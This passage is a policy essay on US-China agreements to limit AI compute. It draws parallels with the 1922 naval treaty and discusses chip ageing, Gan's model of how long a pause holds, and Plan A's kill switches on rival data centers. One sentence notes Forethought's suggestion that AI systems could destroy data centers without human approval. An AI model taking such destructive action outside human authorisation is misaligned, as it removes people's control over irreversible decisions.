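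*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official's critique in Homeland Security News Wire, compares the accord with agreements he used to negotiate for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose conditions on deals that involve foreign investment. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord says that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, so a company that didn't adopt them wouldn't break it. The companies say what they "will" do only once, when they agree to meet regularly to set standards.

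The accord covers how companies control and audit their AI systems, so even an enforceable version would not have stopped any construction. A company could comply fully, or even pause training and delay a new model, while still building data centers. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest builders, have not signed it.

The committee's work shows that the government can hold private companies to detailed commitments when Congress has given it the authority. A law on data centers could use the same approach, with agreements that specify what each company would leave unfinished and penalties for breaking them. American negotiators could then show China those commitments.

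### The case for building to win

Legal power would be of little use if the president did not want to stop. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow anything to "control or stifle" it. He called superintelligence, his term for AI, the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and said it was "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

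There is a serious argument for this position. If AI brings growth comparable to industrialisation, each year of delay deprives people of income and perhaps medical treatments. A country can address many of the dangers without giving a rival a say in how much it builds. Limits also hurt the leader most, since it has the most to lose if the rival cheats. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. Leading the Future, a political group backed by an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a similar argument about AI rules in general. By June, when Ferguson wrote about it, the group had raised more than $125 million in a year.

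Trump has applied this reasoning to much weaker measures than a compute limit. In May he postponed an executive order on voluntary reviews of new models, saying the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to get in the way of that. In June he signed a reduced version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models to the government 30 days before release. If a voluntary review seemed to him too great a risk to the US lead, he would presumably object much more strongly to an agreement to stop building.

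People who hold this view have good reason to build, but they can't use the buildout to bargain. They expect the finished data centers to be worth more than any limit China could accept, so China can't offer them enough to stop. Chinese officials who take the Shenzhen speech at face value will believe the threat to finish and disbelieve any promise to stop. In the worked example, B would then refuse to sign and would build what it could.

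Trump may not mean it as absolutely as he says. Harding also wanted the ships he offered to give up. He called for "a big navy" as president-elect and still felt "very strongly" about the six battlecruisers when he dined with Lodge. He made the offer because Congress had pushed him into talks and because he thought a refusal would help him get the ships built. The public is uneasy about AI, but Congress has not told Trump to negotiate a limit on it. As Hayes observed, an owner who hopes to trade away a programme also has to praise it, so Trump could take a hard line in public and still be willing to deal in private.

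Some supporters of a buildup want it to lead to negotiations. Maurer and Maurer recommend strengthening American nuclear, conventional, cyber and AI capabilities because they think this is the best hope for future arms control. But China could not distinguish building for that purpose from building to win unless the United States said what would make it stop and acquired the legal power to halt construction.

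A president who wanted to trade could ask Congress for that power, which a president who intended only to win would not need. But even before talks began, the request might make lenders hesitate to finance data centers that a treaty could leave unfinished, which would weaken the American threat before China had conceded anything. Companies might instead rush to finish building before the limit took effect, leaving the government with less to offer. Hughes did not have this problem, because the shipyards were working on the navy's orders and continued until the treaty was signed.

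## Whether a frozen compute lead would keep its value

If the United States and China signed a compute limit and both complied, the United States would keep its lead but would have agreed not to widen it. Before signing, a U.S. president would want to know how long that lead would stay valuable. Both governments would also want to know how long the agreement could last before cheating became too tempting.

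### How ships and chips age

The naval treaty's replacement age of twenty years was realistic. The *Mutsu*, the battleship Japan insisted on keeping in 1921, was still serving with Japan's main fleet when war came in 1941. It had been modernised once, in a refit of about two years. Because battleships aged slowly and the treaty allowed very few new ones, the 1922 ratio described the balance between the fleets fairly well until the naval treaties lapsed at the end of 1936.

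AI chips age much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the speed of leading chips doubles roughly every 1.9 to 2.3 years. At those rates, a new chip at the end of a ten-year holiday would be 20 to 40 times as fast as one installed at the start. Large technology companies write off their servers over five or six years, but the investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that two or three would be more realistic.

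Developers also get more from the same chips as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Its data ended in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, so the rate may have changed since.

Neither trend necessarily changes the ratio between two countries, since both may benefit equally. But better algorithms let the smaller stock do more. If the United States has 16 times as much compute as China and both stocks stay fixed, China could train whatever the United States could train when the freeze began once the compute needed for a given capability had halved four times. That would take about 32 months at Epoch AI's central rate, or 20 to 56 months across its range. If both countries' compute also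 doubled every six months, as it might in a race, China would need just under 14 months. This is close to the 13-month lead that IFP expects the present American advantage to provide.

On these assumptions, a freeze would more than double the lead in time that the same ratio provides. The calculation assumes Chinese developers get new algorithms as soon as American ones do. It also leaves out the possibility that research would slow because nobody had extra chips for experiments, which would make the lead last even longer.

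The lead would also last longer if the best algorithms brought gains only at large scale. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario for an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. One reply to its announcement claimed that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another predicted that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on "modest hardware", in which case a lead in data centers would matter little. The 90 per cent figure describes progress by developers whose compute was growing quickly. They had a strong reason to look for methods that used more compute, but under a freeze they would look harder for methods that need less.

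### Where the competition could move

After the 1922 naval treaty limited battleships, the naval powers competed by building cruisers. Countries under a compute limit would likewise look for another way to compete. The most obvious is better algorithms, since a government could hire more researchers without installing more chips. Unlike new cruisers, which did not improve a navy's existing battleships, better algorithms would make every capped chip more useful.

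Countries could also keep competing through chips that the agreement left out. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* considers consumer hardware, such as the graphics cards in home computers. Plan A suggests that if production looked likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to cap it, redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, or do both. A country could also build chip factories during a freeze to expand quickly when it ended.

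Aircraft eventually did more than cruisers to reduce the value of battleships. In December 1941 Japanese planes sank two British capital ships at sea, one of them new. An algorithm that needed few chips would similarly reduce the value of data centers, and negotiators could not write a counting rule for it in advance, just as Hughes could not limit the aircraft of 1941.

### A pause that gets harder to keep

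Even if algorithms did not improve, growth in compute could undermine an agreement that only paused training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem with two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and by borrowing what the leader has discovered. Borrowing closes about a tenth of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to borrow as the gap narrows and must rely increasingly on its own slower research. It therefore takes 12 months to close a six-month lead.

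Both countries then agree to stop making their models more capable while they continue safety research. They keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to cheat with. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months if it starts cheating when the pause begins to 5.74 months if it starts at month 24. This catch-up time, less any delay in restarting, is the leader's response window, the time it has to act on a secret advance before the breach becomes decisive.

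Whether the follower cheats depends on the payoffs. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, but only 1.0 if it is caught in time, because its rival resumes racing. A country therefore does better on average by complying if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32 per cent. As the response window shrinks, inspectors must find violations faster to maintain that chance, which costs more. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

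| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts through month 31.8. The model stops there because too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. With a two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme, cooperation would stop being worthwhile at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

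These dates are illustrative, not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs, and took the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. The results also depend on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In the model, a leader that waited out the whole pause while the follower cheated would temporarily lose its lead but still reach the most advanced level first.

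Changing the assumed danger of a race has an equally large effect. If a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, as in the scenario behind the model, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than restart the race. Its threat to respond to cheating becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. The finding that the window for cooperation shrinks over time seems more reliable than any date, because it held in every version Gan tested that had a window to begin with.

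### What a limit on chips would add

Gan's model also seems to imply that cooperation would last longer under a cap on new compute than under a pause on training alone, though Gan does not draw this conclusion in this form. Gan does not model a mutual cap, but finds that cooperation would end sooner, at month 10.9, if compute doubled every three months instead of six. Slower growth should therefore prolong cooperation. If the follower's compute stayed constant from the start of the pause and Gan's other inputs did not change, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, no matter when it began to cheat.

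A cheater could still do more with the same chips to the extent that people outside the paused programmes published better algorithms. Halving the compute needed for a task helps a cheater about as much as doubling its chips. At Epoch AI's central estimate of one halving every eight months, better algorithms alone would increase what a cheater could do about three-quarters as fast as Gan's growing stock of chips would.

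The other conclusion is that a compute lead may help an agreement last even if it did nothing to produce it. Gan calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. That comparison exaggerates the effect of compute, because the equal follower also borrows nothing from the leader. The paper's formula for a follower that borrows nothing separates the two:

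T = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) × e^(−γd) / κ].

T is the catch-up time, L is the follower's lag of six months, and d is the number of months since the pause began. Research capacity grows at rate γ, doubling every year. κ is the ratio of the follower's research capacity to the leader's. It equals the square root of their compute ratio because extra chips bring diminishing returns. The paper gives the starting values for equal and half compute, and the other values come from the formula.

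| Follower's compute, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start, in months | After 24 months of growing compute |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Half | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| A quarter | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| A sixteenth | 13.4 | 4.4 |

With a 16-to-1 advantage, the leader starts with a window three times as long as it would have against an equal rival. But two years of unlimited construction multiply both countries' compute by 16, and a follower that starts cheating after that can catch up in 4.4 months. In this model, halting construction for two years therefore protects the agreement about as much as the entire American lead does. A government that kept building to preserve its lead would gradually lose the security that the lead gave it.

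A lead also weakens the agreement. If the leader could expect 55 per cent of the control at stake in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat. In Gan's model, cooperation would then end at month 10.8 instead of 18.9, and at 60 per cent it would end at month 2.9. Gan does not connect this share to the size of the lead, so the model does not determine which effect is stronger. China's objection to permanent second place suggests that the temptation would matter.

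### Building more and preparing to destroy it

Plan A would let compute keep growing instead of freezing it. In this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid an AI race. They pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040, but they build data centers throughout. The extra compute makes both countries much richer and runs large numbers of AI systems that work on safety. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

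The later the agreement broke down, the more dangerous the breakdown would be. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would let AI systems improve themselves about five times as fast. Forethought estimates that a race that would have taken a year without the agreement would take about two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the agreement broke down, he wanted things to "return to the pre-deal status quo". Plan A therefore makes compute built after the agreement easy to destroy. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would control kill switches in its rival's data centers. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could attack them, and China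 would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. The plan's name for this arrangement is mutually assured compute destruction.

Each country would also keep some compute in storage, equal to what it had before the agreement. Forethought gives the stored shares as 80 per cent for the United States and 8 per cent for China, while the shares of working compute in 2040 would be 35 and 20 per cent. Destroying the working data centers would therefore return the United States to its old lead of 10 to 1. But the stored chips would be more than a decade old by 2040 unless the United States replaced them.

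The 1922 treaty required each government to scrap ships, and they did so while the agreement was popular. Under Plan A, each government would destroy its rival's data centers only if the agreement failed, in the middle of a crisis. Forethought doubts that they would go through with it. If the United States cheated, China could respond only by starting a process that would destroy both countries' data centers. The American developers might already have copied their best models elsewhere, in which case China would lose its data centers and remain behind.

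Fear of retaliation, which stops each side from attacking in nuclear deterrence, would here stop China from enforcing the agreement. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly replace what it had lost. By then, these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests that AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval, but Washington and Beijing have so far agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

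There are also practical objections. A delay of a few days in detecting a breach or destroying the data centers might be too long, and a cheater could disable the kill switches in advance. If Europe also had advanced AI, the United States might have to rely on China to destroy some European data centers. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Congress and the courts would have a say.

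In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes a critic who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers. Zvi does not think persuading them would be especially hard if the economic benefits were large enough, but opposition in Texas to data centers owned by American companies suggests it might be hard. Plan A puts the chance of something like the plan happening at only 5 to 20 per cent.

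Plan A's main defence of continued building is that an agreement has to deliver something before it collapses. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, cites arms treaties that lasted a few decades at most. It also expects better chips and algorithms eventually to let a university-sized computer train dangerous AI, after which neither country could be sure the other was complying. The plan estimates that inspectors could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

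That is far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, largely because the cheater in that example uses its national programme rather than a small hidden stock. How long an agreement could last may therefore depend less on the size of the lead than on how much compute a country could use without its rival noticing.

### Scrapping, storing or reusing chips

Forethought leans instead towards banning new data centers and chip factories while letting software improve slowly, which is much closer to Hughes's holiday. It argues mainly that this choice is easier to reverse, because governments could add compute after a freeze but would find it very hard to destroy compute they had already built. The drawbacks are that new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that large models may be easier to supervise than efficient ones whose reasoning people cannot read.

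A freeze would still leave the parties to decide what to do with the capacity they no longer wanted to use for training.

| What the owner does | What it keeps | How soon the forbidden work could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Scraps an unfinished battleship | Some guns, armour and boilers | Three or four years, the time to build a new ship |
| Destroys chips | The building and its power supply | When factories have made new chips |
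| Stores chips | Chips that lose value every year | Probably weeks or months |
| Uses chips to serve customers | The income | Almost at once |
| Leaves a data center without chips | The building and its power supply | When the owner can buy and install chips |

After the naval treaties lapsed, the first new American battleship took about three and a half years to build, and Japan took four years to build the *Yamato*. A navy that discovered a rival's new battleship halfway through construction had time to respond. Rivals would get much less warning if a country broke a compute limit with chips it already had in storage or was using to serve customers.

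Destroying chips would not necessarily make an agreement safer. In Gan's model, a country's ability to restart quickly deters its rival from cheating. A country that had scrapped its chips would lose this ability, and would be at a serious disadvantage if its rival had hidden some. If both countries stored their chips instead, each could respond to cheating, but each would also have the means to cheat.

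Data centers that never received their chips avoid part of this problem. By Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, most of a data center's cost is computing equipment, which also loses value fastest. If construction stopped before the equipment arrived, the owner would still have land, a building and a grid connection, which can stay useful for decades. The owner would need a large delivery of chips to restart, and a rival could watch for that at the factories. Until its chips arrive, a data center is therefore better to trade in a negotiation than a full one, just as unfinished battleships were better to trade than finished ones in 1921.
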